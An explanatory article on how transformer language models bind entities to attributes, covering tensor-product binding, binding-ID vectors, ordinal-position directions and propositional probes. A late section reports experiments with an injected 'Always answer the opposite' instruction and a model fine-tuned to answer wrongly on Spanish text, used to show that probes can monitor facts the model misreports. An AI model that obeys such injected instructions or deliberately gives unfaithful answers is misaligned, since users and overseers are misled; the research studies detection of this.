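# How trained transformers bind entities to attributes, and whether the binding is structured

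## The binding problem and how it is studied in transformers

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which entity. A scene with a green square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a scene with a blue square and a green circle, so a system that records only which features are present cannot distinguish them. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, face the same problem whenever a text mentions two or more things of the same kind. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who lives in the capital city of France, and Bob, who lives in the capital city of Thailand. To name Bob's city, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can store the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. But the link between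 Bob and Thailand exists only in this text, so the model has to build it while reading, in its activations, the numbers it computes for each input.

### Why a sum of features loses the pairing

Neural networks represent things as vectors, and the simplest way to combine several things in one vector is to add their vectors. Suppose that green is (1, 0, 0, 0), blue is (0, 1, 0, 0), square is (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle is (0, 0, 0, 1). A scene with a green square, (1, 0, 1, 0), and a blue circle, (0, 1, 0, 1), then adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A scene with a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a green circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), has the same total.

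For any four vectors, (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d). Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, give this identity as the reason for the "superposition catastrophe", in which adding items together destroys the record of how they were grouped. Longer vectors or a better decoder would not help, because the decoder receives the same input for both groupings.

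Summing vectors loses order in the same way. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that adding one vector for each digit gives the same result for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. They raise this against the linear representation hypothesis, a common working assumption in interpretability research, which they formulate as the claim that a network's internal state is a sum of concept vectors. Yet small networks that they trained to copy or reverse six-digit sequences reached perfect accuracy, so the state those networks pass from input to output must encode the order of the digits as well as which digits are present.

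One solution is to give every pair its own unit or direction, such as one for "green square" and another for "green circle". In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky calculates that representing sequences this way takes as many units as the number of elements times the number of positions, with most of the units idle at any moment. Ten colours and ten shapes would need a hundred units, compared with twenty for separate features. The scheme also loses information about similarity, because the unit for a green square has no more in common with the unit for a green circle than with the unit for a red triangle.

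### Binding by tensor product

Binding was already a known problem for neural networks in 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with such networks, lacked the compositional structure that symbolic systems have by design. The classical answer began as a reply to them, and Smolensky (1990) worked it out in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*.

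Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles, which are places in the structure, each occupied by an item called a filler. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the products in a grid. This grid is the tensor product of the two vectors, written ⊗, and is equivalent to their outer product. To represent several bindings at once, one adds their grids.

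For the two-shape scene, let the shapes be the roles and the colours the fillers, with green = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (1, 1). Each row below corresponds to one entry of the colour vector, and each column to one entry of the shape vector.

```
green ⊗ square     blue ⊗ circle      whole scene

    1  0               3  3               4  3
    2  0       +       1  1       =       3  1
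```

Swapping the colours gives a different matrix, with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2). Only the right column changes. The left column is still (4, 3) because both shape vectors begin with 1, which makes that column the sum of the green and blue vectors in both scenes.

Unbinding, the reverse step, recovers the filler of a given role. It needs a vector whose dot product is 1 with the wanted role and 0 with every other role. For the square, that vector is (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (1, 1). Multiplying the scene matrix by this vector gives 4 − 3 = 1 from the top row and 3 − 1 = 2 from the bottom row. The result is (1, 2), the vector for green. The same operation on the exchanged scene gives (3, 1), the vector for blue.

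Smolensky proved that this recovery is exact whenever each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional role vectors allow only two independent shapes, so with a third, exact unbinding of all three would fail. A simpler method uses the role vector itself as the probe, but it would fail badly here. Multiplying the scene matrix by (1, 0) gives (4, 3), an even mixture of green and blue, because the vectors for square and circle are not at right angles. When role vectors are at right angles, this method returns the correct filler, up to a scaling factor.

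Whether the two scenes can be told apart depends on the choice of roles. If the roles were "colour" and "shape" instead of the particular shapes, the first scene would be green ⊗ colour + square ⊗ shape + blue ⊗ colour + circle ⊗ shape, and the exchanged scene would contain the same four terms. Smolensky notes the same problem for pairs of letters. With "first position" and "second position" as roles, the sum for ab and cd equals the sum for ad and cb. Binding an attribute directly to its entity avoids this problem but creates another. Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, considers a little star next to a red star. Binding "little" to "star" and "red" to "star" and adding the results gives the same vector as one little red star. Giving each object its own identity vector and binding all of the object's properties to it solves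 this.

The tensor product also grows. Binding two vectors of length n produces n² numbers, and binding in a third produces n³. A vector symbolic architecture, a name that Gayler coined, is an engineered system that stores structures in vectors of one fixed length, with defined operations for binding items and for adding them together. One such binding operation is the circular convolution that Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, proposed. It compresses the grid of n² products back to n numbers by summing along diagonals that wrap around the edges. For two vectors c and x of length three, the result is

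```
t0 = c0·x0 + c2·x1 + c1·x2
t1 = c1·x0 + c0·x1 + c2·x2
t2 = c2·x0 + c1·x1 + c0·x2
```

Because of the compression, unbinding returns a noisy copy of the partner, which the system must then match to the closest item in a stored list. Plate estimates that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 known items.

### Where a transformer can keep a pair

An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has no built-in binding operation of this kind. Any binding it does is learned in training and uses general-purpose parts, only a few of which matter here.

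A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at a position is called its residual stream. Part of each update comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and the rest comes from a small network that works on each position separately.

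Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, sets out the standard equations. At each position, an attention head (one of several that run in parallel) multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the positions it can attend to, divides by the square root of the key dimension, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. In effect, the query describes what to look for, the key is an address and the value is the content to copy. Dhayalkar also interprets attention as a soft version of unbinding, but argues for this conceptually, without experiments.

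To continue the text "The square is green, the circle is blue. The circle is" correctly, a model has to choose "blue" over "green". If an attention head at the last position scores "blue" at 4 and "green" at 0 after scaling, and we ignore the other positions, the attention weights are about 0.98 and 0.02, so the head copies almost only "blue". The meanings of the words don't explain the higher score, because both are colour words and the meaning of "blue" has nothing to do with circles. Something at the position of "blue" has to connect it to the circle: its place in the text, a copy of the circle's identity, or a tag that both words share. The binding vectors that Feng and Steinhardt report are shared tags.

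Here the binding is spread over several token positions. "Green" and "blue" keep separate vectors, which avoids the problem with a plain sum. Smolensky described a similar arrangement in older networks, which set aside a separate pool of units for each slot in a structure. He compared the pools to registers and objected that they fill up all at once, leaving no room for another item. A transformer gains a new position with every token, so it does not run out within its context window, but it needs a way to find the right position.

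When a single vector has to represent the whole scene, there are no separate positions to look up. A plain sum would lose the pairing, so the vector has to preserve it with a tensor product, a direction for each whole pair, or some other code. Zhang and McCoy study such cases. In their sequence networks, which are recurrent networks rather than transformers, the decoder has to reproduce six digits from one final state. They also examine models that encode a sentence as a single vector.

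Evidence about one arrangement is easy to mistake for evidence about the other. A model can answer questions about Alice and Bob flawlessly by looking up positions, without forming a vector that holds both pairs. Even if it does form such a vector, it may still answer by going back to the original words.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers use two main tools to study how a model handles binding. The simpler one is the linear probe, a classifier trained to read a property from activations. It computes Wh + b, where h is the activation vector and the weights W and biases b are fitted to labelled examples, and picks the answer with the highest score. To test for binding, researchers have to use labels that depend on the pairing, such as "the colour of the square". A probe that detects green somewhere in the scene shows that the model represents the colour, but not that it binds the colour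 to an object.

Such a probe must fail on a plain sum, because both scenes have the same vector. It can succeed on the tensor product because unbinding is a linear operation, and Zhang and McCoy use this connection to construct probes directly from fitted role and filler vectors. Written as one row, the scene matrix above is (4, 3, 3, 1) and the exchanged one is (4, 1, 3, 2). A probe with weights (−1, 1, 1, −1) scores them at 1 and −2, so the sign of the score gives the colour of the square. A successful probe rules out the plain sum but does not establish a tensor product, because a vector with a separate direction for "green square" would pass the same test.

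Successful decoding also does not establish that the model uses the information the probe reads. The experimenter fitted the probe's weights W, but the model's later layers have their own weights and may not use the direction the probe found. For instance, Zhang and McCoy analyse the vector at the full stop of a sentence in several language models, and their trained probes recover the subject, verb and object from it with high accuracy. However, attention can still read from the positions of the subject, verb and object themselves. Decoding from the full stop therefore cannot show whether the model would use that vector or those earlier positions to answer a question about the sentence.

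In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run and observes how the output changes. Feng and Steinhardt, who use the broader term causal mediation analysis, first run the model on a target text, such as one that places Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and store the activations. They do the same with a source text that has other people and countries. Then they overwrite the activations at one token of the target, for example "France", with those at the matching token of the source, across all layers. They ask the model where each person lives and measure the probability it gives to each possible answer. They keep the target text's other stored activations fixed instead of letting the model recompute them, because they want to know what a position stores, not how the model builds later positions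 from it.

If the answer about Alice changes to the source country while the answer about Bob stays the same, the replaced activations carry the country, and the new country has taken the old one's place in the pair. If neither answer changes, the activations may play no causal part in the answers, or the same information may also be stored elsewhere. Feng and Steinhardt found that both the token of a name and the token right after it encode the binding information for that person, so they replace the two together. If the answers fit neither text, the intervention has disrupted something in the model, but the result doesn't show what.

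A null result can also mislead when an experiment targets the pairing itself. Suppose an experimenter takes the activation at "green" from "The circle is green, the square is blue" and patches it into "The square is green, the circle is blue". The word and its position are the same in both texts. If the vector at "green" contains the identity of its partner, both colour vectors in the patched text now link to the circle and neither links to the square, so the answers should shift. If the vector contains only a tag for "first pair", the answers should stay the same, because green belongs to the first pair in both texts. The vector would still carry binding information, but detecting it would require a source text with green in the second pair.

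## Binding vectors added to entities and attributes

If a language model tells Alice's country from Bob's by tagging the words, the tag at "Alice" has to match the tag at "France". Feng and Steinhardt call such a tag a binding ID. It is simply a number k, with 0 for the first pair in the text, 1 for the second, and so on. Their hypothesis is that the model records this number at both words of a pair by adding a binding vector to each:

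```
activation at entity e     =  f_E(e) + b_E(k)
activation at attribute a  =  f_A(a) + b_A(k)
```

The vector f_E(Alice) depends only on the name and f_A(France) only on the country. b_E(0) and b_A(0) depend only on the number of the pair, so any name in the first pair would get the same b_E(0). b_E(0) and b_A(0) need not be equal, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks up the pair number k stored at "Alice" and retrieves the attribute with the same k.

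The binding vectors help only if "France" and "Thailand" have separate token positions. If the model added their activations together, the sum would be f_A(France) + b_A(0) + f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1), and swapping the two binding vectors would not change it.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the hypothesis mainly on Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-30b, using their capitals task. Each text follows the pattern of the Alice and Bob example, and the model has to name the city where one of the two people lives. All names, countries and capitals are single tokens.

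### Replacing one activation

The formula implies that the vector at "France" contains nothing about Alice. Suppose another text places Carol in Italy and Dan in Japan. The activation at "Italy" should be f_A(Italy) + b_A(0), because Italy is also in the first pair of its text. Replacing the activation at "France" with this one should therefore make the model place Alice in Italy without changing its answer about Bob. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability.

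In the interchange interventions, replacing a country's activation made the model give a high probability to the new country's capital when asked about the person paired with that country. Its answer about the other person stayed the same. Replacing a name's activation made the model pair the new name with the original country. Replacing both activations in a pair made the model pair the new name with the new country, and a question about the original name then produced roughly equal probabilities for the candidate answers. The model therefore had no other usable record of where the original person lived.

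If the model looked up the vector at "Italy" by Carol's identity, it could not have retrieved that vector when asked about Alice. It must use something that the two texts share. This could be a common tag for the first pair or the token position, because "Italy" and "France" were at the same position in their respective texts.

### Moving activations to other positions

LLaMA encodes word order with rotary position embeddings. Before an attention head takes the dot product of a query and a key, it rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position. Each layer applies this rotation to its own queries and keys, not to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore change the position that attention uses for an activation without changing the activation itself.

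Feng and Steinhardt used this to move the two names one token at a time until they had swapped places, and then did the same with the two countries. Moving the names hardly changed the probabilities. With the countries, the probabilities shifted slightly and gradually, and a country that moved later in the text became more probable whichever person the question named. If position alone determined the pairing, each swap would have reversed the answers.

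They regard this shift as a bias because it does not depend on the pairing. Rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens, which would favour the later country. Subtracting a country's average score over both questions removes the effect and recovers the right pairing. For the accuracy figures in their later experiments, they make a similar correction by subtracting the median log probability for each attribute, and then compare only the attributes in the text. An accuracy of 1.00 means that the correct answer always scored higher than the other candidates, but it may not always have been the model's most probable next word.

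The position test concerns how the model finds vectors it has already written, and doesn't show what determined the tag. In these texts the first pair mentioned always has k = 0, so both a tag that records order of mention and a more abstract label would pass the test.

Feng and Steinhardt informally derive the binding ID mechanism from factorizability and position independence together. Factorizability means that, for any word and any tag, one can take the vector for that combination from a suitable text. Position independence means that one can then rearrange these vectors freely, and which words go together depends only on their tags. The argument does not show how the model combines a word with its tag, so the claim that it does so by addition needs separate evidence.

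### Switching pairs by vector arithmetic

No experiment on these activations can recover b_E(0) or b_A(0) alone, because subtracting a constant vector from every b_A and adding it to every f_A would leave every sum f_A + b_A unchanged. But the difference b_A(1) − b_A(0) would stay the same, and adding it to b_A(0) is enough to produce b_A(1).

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference, written Δ_A, from 500 samples by subtracting activations at the first country from activations at the second country of another text and taking the average. The countries varied at random, so their own contributions should cancel. They estimated Δ_E from the names in the same way. To switch the countries' tags, they added Δ_A at the first country and subtracted it at the second. In the text about Alice and Bob, this changes the activations as follows:

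```
               before                       after
Alice      f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)         f_E(Alice) + b_E(0)
France     f_A(France) + b_A(0)        f_A(France) + b_A(1)
Bob        f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)           f_E(Bob) + b_E(1)
Thailand   f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)      f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)
```

Alice still has tag 0, but the country with tag 0 is now Thailand, so the model should answer "Bangkok" when asked about her and "Paris" when asked about Bob. Switching only the names' tags should have the same effect. Switching both sets of tags should restore the original answers, because Alice and France would then share tag 1. Feng and Steinhardt call these changes mean interventions. The table gives the accuracy under the pairing in the original text.

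| Tags switched | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Names and countries | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model that had lost the pairings would guess between the two cities and score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean that the model almost always gave the other person's city. The recovery in the last row shows that the added vectors did little damage beyond changing the tags. Adding random vectors of the same length left accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00, so the direction of the difference matters.

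One fixed shift thus changes the tag for many different countries, as the additive formula predicts. The activation at each position could still be a tensor product, however. If the activation at a country were c ⊗ t, for a country vector c and a tag t, we could write c = m + d, where m is the mean of all the country vectors. Then c ⊗ t = m ⊗ t + d ⊗ t. The term m ⊗ t is the same for every country with that tag, so it would act like a binding vector, and the averaging would pick it out. The mean interventions therefore show that an additive part is enough to control the answer, but the activation may also contain a part that depends on word and tag together.

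The model also uses the new pairing in further inference. In a harder task, the text says of Elizabeth only that she lives in the capital of France. The question then adds a list such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asks which colour she likes. Feng and Steinhardt ran this task on the larger LLaMA-65b, which scored 0.73 and 0.79 for the two people without any intervention. Switching one side of the pairs lowered the scores to between 0.24 and 0.28, and switching both raised them again to 0.71 and 0.77. If the scoring compares two candidate colours, a complete switch would turn 0.73 and 0.79 into 0.27 and 0.21, so the model seems to reason from the altered pairing about as well as from the original.

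### Which vectors work as tags

A binding ID is a whole number, but the vectors that encode these IDs form a continuous range. Feng and Steinhardt studied this in LLaMA-13b, a smaller model that made the many runs practical. They first used texts with three entity-attribute pairs to estimate how the second and third binding vectors differ from the first. These two differences span a plane. With the first vector at the origin, the second lies at (1, 0) and the third at (0, 1), and any other point in the plane is a mixture that the model may never have produced itself.

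They then took a text with two pairs and erased the binding by giving the second pair the same tag as the first, which reduced accuracy to chance. Next they added the vector for a different point of the plane to each pair. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 when the two points were close together, but the model answered correctly again when they were far apart. This held for points between the original tags and for points outside the triangle those tags form, including some with negative coordinates.

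The model therefore seems able to use any two vectors from this part of the activation space as labels, rather than a few fixed ones, provided they are far enough apart. Vectors in random directions do not work, so Feng and Steinhardt conclude that binding vectors occupy their own subspace. They speculate that some attention heads compare binding vectors directly, giving high scores to matching vectors and low scores to distant ones, but they did not search for such heads.

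### Other tasks and other models

If the tags are independent of content, vectors from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts about capitals, each with three pairs. They subtracted the differences between the tags, which brought accuracy close to chance (0.33), and then added differences estimated from another task.

| Source of the added vectors | Example or description | Accuracy on the capitals task |
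|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name followed by a description of the person | 0.47 |
| Random directions | Vectors with no source text | 0.31 |
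| No vectors | Tags left erased | 0.30 |

Adding the task's own vectors back largely undoes the subtraction, so 0.88 is the natural ceiling. The vectors from parallel lists come within 0.01 of it. Both names precede both countries in those lists, so a tag for "words in the same clause" could not have formed the pairs. The vectors from the shapes task, where colours serve as entities and shapes as attributes, close about 70 per cent of the gap between chance and the ceiling. Much of the tag is therefore shared across subjects and sentence forms, and the rest may be specific to each or lost to estimation error.

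On the biographies, the intervention recovers only about a quarter of the gap. The attributes there are usually a sentence long, and the model has to infer the person's occupation from the description. Feng and Steinhardt therefore did not expect an intervention at a single attribute token to work. Replacing single activations worked for names but failed for descriptions, because it changed only the first token of the description.

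The same arithmetic works for statements that link three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts" and "Samuel from Italy likes swimming". Feng and Steinhardt kept one kind of term the same in both statements (here, the country), gave a second in the question and asked for the third. They tested all six arrangements. Accuracy under the original pairing was 1.00 without intervention, at most 0.03 with one side switched, and at least 0.99 with both switched. So a name, a country or a hobby can serve as either end of the link. But because one term was the same in both statements, the model could answer using only the link between the other two. A stricter test would use a text with two Carols and two Italians, where only the combination of name and country identifies the hobby.

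To compare models, Feng and Steinhardt used three pairs and shifted every tag by one place, so that the first person should take the second attribute, the second person the third, and the third person the first. A model that was merely confused would choose each attribute a third of the time, so a high score requires the specific new pairing. They tested the LLaMA models, except the 65-billion-parameter one, and Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI. The interventions worked better in larger models, and every sufficiently large model in both families responded as predicted. They take this as evidence that larger models have more orderly representations, contrary to the common expectation that larger networks are harder to interpret.

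Size may matter less when a network has only one task to learn. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained a transformer of roughly 100 million parameters from scratch on sequences of two entity-attribute pairs followed by a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". When the query was about the first pair, they took the activation at the final position, subtracted the mean for first-pair queries and added the mean for second-pair queries. The model then gave the other attribute in 100 per cent of cases, even for entities not used to compute the means. The result depends on the training data, since the rate fell to 23 per cent with a vocabulary of only five tokens.

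Li and Webb also compared prompts that list the same pairs in opposite orders and ask about the same entity. The correct answer is the same in both, but the entity's pair has a different number. Copying the output of either of two attention heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the wrong attribute, the one in the pair with the copied number. Those heads therefore carry the pair's number rather than the entity's identity. This intervention acts on the question, so it supports lookup by tag but does not test whether the activations at the original pairs are sums.

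### How far the evidence reaches

The 2023 experiments are strong within a narrow setting. Switching the vectors on either the entities or the attributes almost always switched the pairings, and switching both restored the original pairings. This would be hard to explain if the added vectors only disrupted the model. But the texts contained two or three pairs in short, fixed sentences, and the successful attribute interventions all used single tokens. The results do not show that models use the same vectors to keep track of a dozen characters in a story, where a description may run over several sentences.

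The estimates are also averages, so anything that differs systematically between the first and second country in a text will end up in Δ_A, whether or not the model uses it for binding. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, returned to this problem with Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They found 50 directions, out of 5,120, for which swapping only the activations' components along those directions is enough to exchange pairs. This supports the separation of word and tag in a newer model. For exchanging the second and third pairs, these directions worked better than those from mean differences. Feng and colleagues suggest that the averages contain errors irrelevant to binding, or that binding vectors vary from text to text. In either case, b(k) would only approximate what the model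 computes in a particular text.

They also report that the binding vectors at a name and at its country are "not quite the same vector", which qualifies the picture of a shared tag. They hypothesize that the vector changes as it passes through the layers. The model has 40 layers and seems to read the tag at the name around layer 15, but the tag at the country only around layer 30. The two words would then share a pair number, but their vectors would differ when the model uses them.

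Longer lists narrow the claim further. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 groups. They use "positional" to mean retrieval by the group's number, k, rather than by token position. In gemma-2-2b-it, the smallest model, this signal controls the answer at the beginning and end of a 20-group list but accounts for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the model also relies on the words themselves. They add that the 2023 study asked only for the last item in a group, which is true of its capitals task, but its shapes and three-term tasks also asked for words that come first. The small number of pairs in the 2023 study is the more serious limitation.

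The formula also has exceptions even in short texts. Feng and Steinhardt found that in one multiple-choice format, the model binds a label directly to its option without a binding ID. The formula also gives each word a single tag, so it does not cover a word that belongs to two pairs. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that this case is difficult for open-source models.

The effect of the number k on the answers is better established than what k represents. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested several model families, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, on texts of seven pairs. They found a direction in the activations that tracks the order in which entities appear, and moving an entity's activation along it makes the model choose a later attribute. Adding filler words at the start of the text shifted the token positions but barely changed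 this signal, which agrees with the earlier result on position. The signal also persisted when the text mentioned the items together without relating them. Binding vectors may therefore be, at least in part, a record of order, which the model can use as a tag because paired words usually have the same place in their respective sequences.

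## What the binding subspace encodes and how facts can be read from it

Binding vectors may encode little more than each pair's position in the text, such as first, second or third. A model could then answer most test questions by matching entities and attributes by position, without representing which attribute belongs to which entity. Facts read from the model's activations would then be wrong when a text lists the attributes in a different order from the entities they belong to.

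### A direction for order of mention

Dai and colleagues (2024) used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and ending "Box Z contains the". They took the activation at the box's letter in that last phrase from 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, such as layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned, regardless of the boxes' letters.

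Dai and colleagues then pushed the first box's activation along this direction in equal steps. One step should make the model output the second box's object, two steps the third's, and so on. In one text the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and one to six steps produced stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. Only the third output was wrong; it should have been coat. Across the three box texts printed as examples, 15 of the 18 edits gave the predicted object and the other three gave an object next to it. Averaged over the whole dataset, each object's score peaks at roughly the matching number of steps. Dai and colleagues suggest that the misses occur because each position in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within a range or skips one.

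The edits also worked for five other relations, such as "is sold by", and in Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Float-7B, which was fine-tuned on code. They changed the scores about twice as much in Float-7B as in Llama 2. Dai and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the training on code, but they also multiplied the edits by 5 in Float-7B and by 3 in Llama 2, so the two results are not directly comparable.

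All these edits act on the box named in the question. They show that the model can use ordinal position to look up the answer, but they don't show what the model stored at the box and object tokens when it first processed them. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Token position and ordinal number

An address based on order is compatible with the finding that binding does not depend on position, because a pair's ordinal number is different from a token's position. If we put "As everyone knows," in front of the sentences about Alice and Bob, every later word moves to a new token position, but Bob is still the second person. Moving Bob's activation to another position, as Feng and Steinhardt did, likewise leaves any ordinal number stored in it unchanged.

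Dai and colleagues separated order from token position in several ways besides adding filler words at the start. In one test they repeated a statement such as "the PC is in Box Z", which moves the later boxes to later token positions without introducing a new box. This let them compare the second box in one text with the third box in another at the same token position, and the boxes still lined up by order. In another test they inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. A step along the direction still made the model name the second object, whereas a change in token position would have led to an "ah".

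They also let several objects share a box, so that the fourth object might belong to the second box and counting objects would give a different number from counting boxes. Objects still tended to lie closer to their own box along the order direction than to other boxes, which suggests that the number partly reflects the group a word belongs to.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds a similarly compact signal in queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares. It reports that the part carrying order usually has two or three dimensions, and the part carrying the word's identity has nine or ten.

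### Finding the subspace from second derivatives

Feng and colleagues searched for the binding subspace without assuming that it encodes order. They supposed that the model compares the tag of an entity with the tag of an attribute through some matrix H, so that b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(k′) is large when k = k′ and small otherwise. To estimate H, they started from texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore" and erased the binding by moving the tags of both names to their midpoint, and those of both countries to theirs. The model could then only guess. Next they added small vectors in opposite directions:

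```
John + x      Spain + y      Mary − x      Singapore − y
```

Let F(x, y) be the probability of the correct country, averaged over the two questions. With no added vectors, F is 0.5. Adding x alone should not help, because the names now differ but the countries still carry the same tag. Adding y alone should not help for the same reason. Only the combination of x and y changes F, so near zero F is roughly 0.5 + xᵀHy, and differentiating once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H. In one dimension with H = 0.1, x = y = 1 raises F to 0.6, while x = 1 and y = −1 lowers it to 0.4, which means the model favours the exchanged pairs.

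Feng and colleagues averaged over 20 texts, and the computation took about five hours on a few data-centre GPUs. They applied singular value decomposition, which breaks H into pairs of directions ranked by strength, with one direction in each pair for entities and one for attributes. As the previous section described, the strongest 50 directions are enough to exchange pairs.

Feng and colleagues used derivatives because a method trained on examples may learn only the tags that occur in them. They compared their method with distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a subspace where swapping components has a desired effect. Both methods used texts with two pairs. In longer texts, the subspace from distributed alignment search could exchange the first and second pairs but not the second and third, while the subspace from derivatives could exchange any two.

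From the entity directions they built a score for how strongly any two tokens belong together:

```
d(s, t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t
```

Here z_s and z_t are the activations of the two tokens at layer 15, the columns of U are the 50 directions, and S contains their strengths. The formula projects both activations onto the subspace, weights each direction by its squared strength, and takes the dot product. The score groups each name with its country in "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy" and also in "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", where no sentence boundary separates the pairs.

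### From pairs of tokens to propositions

Producing a fact such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru) requires recognising "Greg" and "Peru" as well as scoring the pair. Feng and colleagues trained four linear probes to recognise such words, covering 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. Each probe compares the activation at a token with one direction per word and returns the best match, or nothing if every match falls below a threshold. A propositional probe uses these four probes to find all the names and attributes in a text, then attaches each attribute to the name with which it has the highest score d.

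These word lists allow 4,260 possible facts, and a separate probe for each would need examples of that fact. The combined method needs 131 word directions and one score. This saving depends on the kind of attribute determining the relation. A country always means "lives in", for example, so the method could not distinguish where someone lives from where that person was born.

Each test text gives a country, a food and an occupation for two people. Feng and colleagues wrote the facts into a template, had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as a short story, and had it translate the story into Spanish. They fitted the word directions on templates only but chose the thresholds using separate stories and translations. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each fact. "Exact" in the table is the share of texts with all six facts right and nothing added. "Overlap" is the Jaccard index, the number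 of facts in both the output and the true set divided by the number in either.

| Texts | Exact, asking | Exact, probes | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, instruction to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, same instruction | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
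| Spanish stories, same instruction | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

On stories, the probes make at least one mistake in 45 per cent of texts. The average overlap across all stories is 0.90, so the texts with mistakes average about 0.78. One wrong fact out of six already lowers the overlap to 0.71, so the probes typically get only one fact wrong in these texts.

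Much of the loss comes from errors in recognising words. The four word probes, scored separately on the Spanish stories, find the right set of names in 92 per cent of texts, countries in 88, occupations in 74 and foods in 58. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 35 per cent of texts, not far above the whole method's 26 per cent. For the English stories, the same calculation gives 68 per cent, while the whole method achieves 55. Errors in pairing would account for the remaining gap.

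The binding score is still essential for matching words to their owners. When Feng and colleagues replaced its subspace with a random one, or with one from distributed alignment search, the overlap on templates fell to between 0.33 and 0.35. A set with the right words but only three of its six pairings correct scores 0.33, so these versions did no better than guessing the owner.

### When the model's answer departs from the text

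The lower rows of the table cover cases where the model's answers contradict the text it was given. In the first, the text begins with "Always answer the opposite", a simple stand-in for a malicious instruction hidden in a document. The model's answers become much less accurate, while the probes' accuracy barely changes. In the second, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the text is in Spanish. The probes' exact-match score also falls, from 0.26 to 0.09, but their overlap of 0.68 means they still recover most of the facts.

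Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often encode the context faithfully but decode it unfaithfully. Part of this follows from the model's design. In a transformer that predicts text from left to right, the activations at "Greg" and "Peru" depend only on the text up to that point, so a later question cannot alter them. The instruction comes earlier and could have changed them, and fine-tuning could have changed the weights that produce them. The instruction and fine-tuning tests are therefore informative, although a model that gives the opposite answer when told to is also just following an instruction.

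To test for gender bias, a text might say that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, then that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Both the model's answers and the binding scores were more accurate when the genders fitted the stereotype, but the gap was much smaller for the scores. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter while the model is forming the pairs, and reading the pairs can't remove that part.

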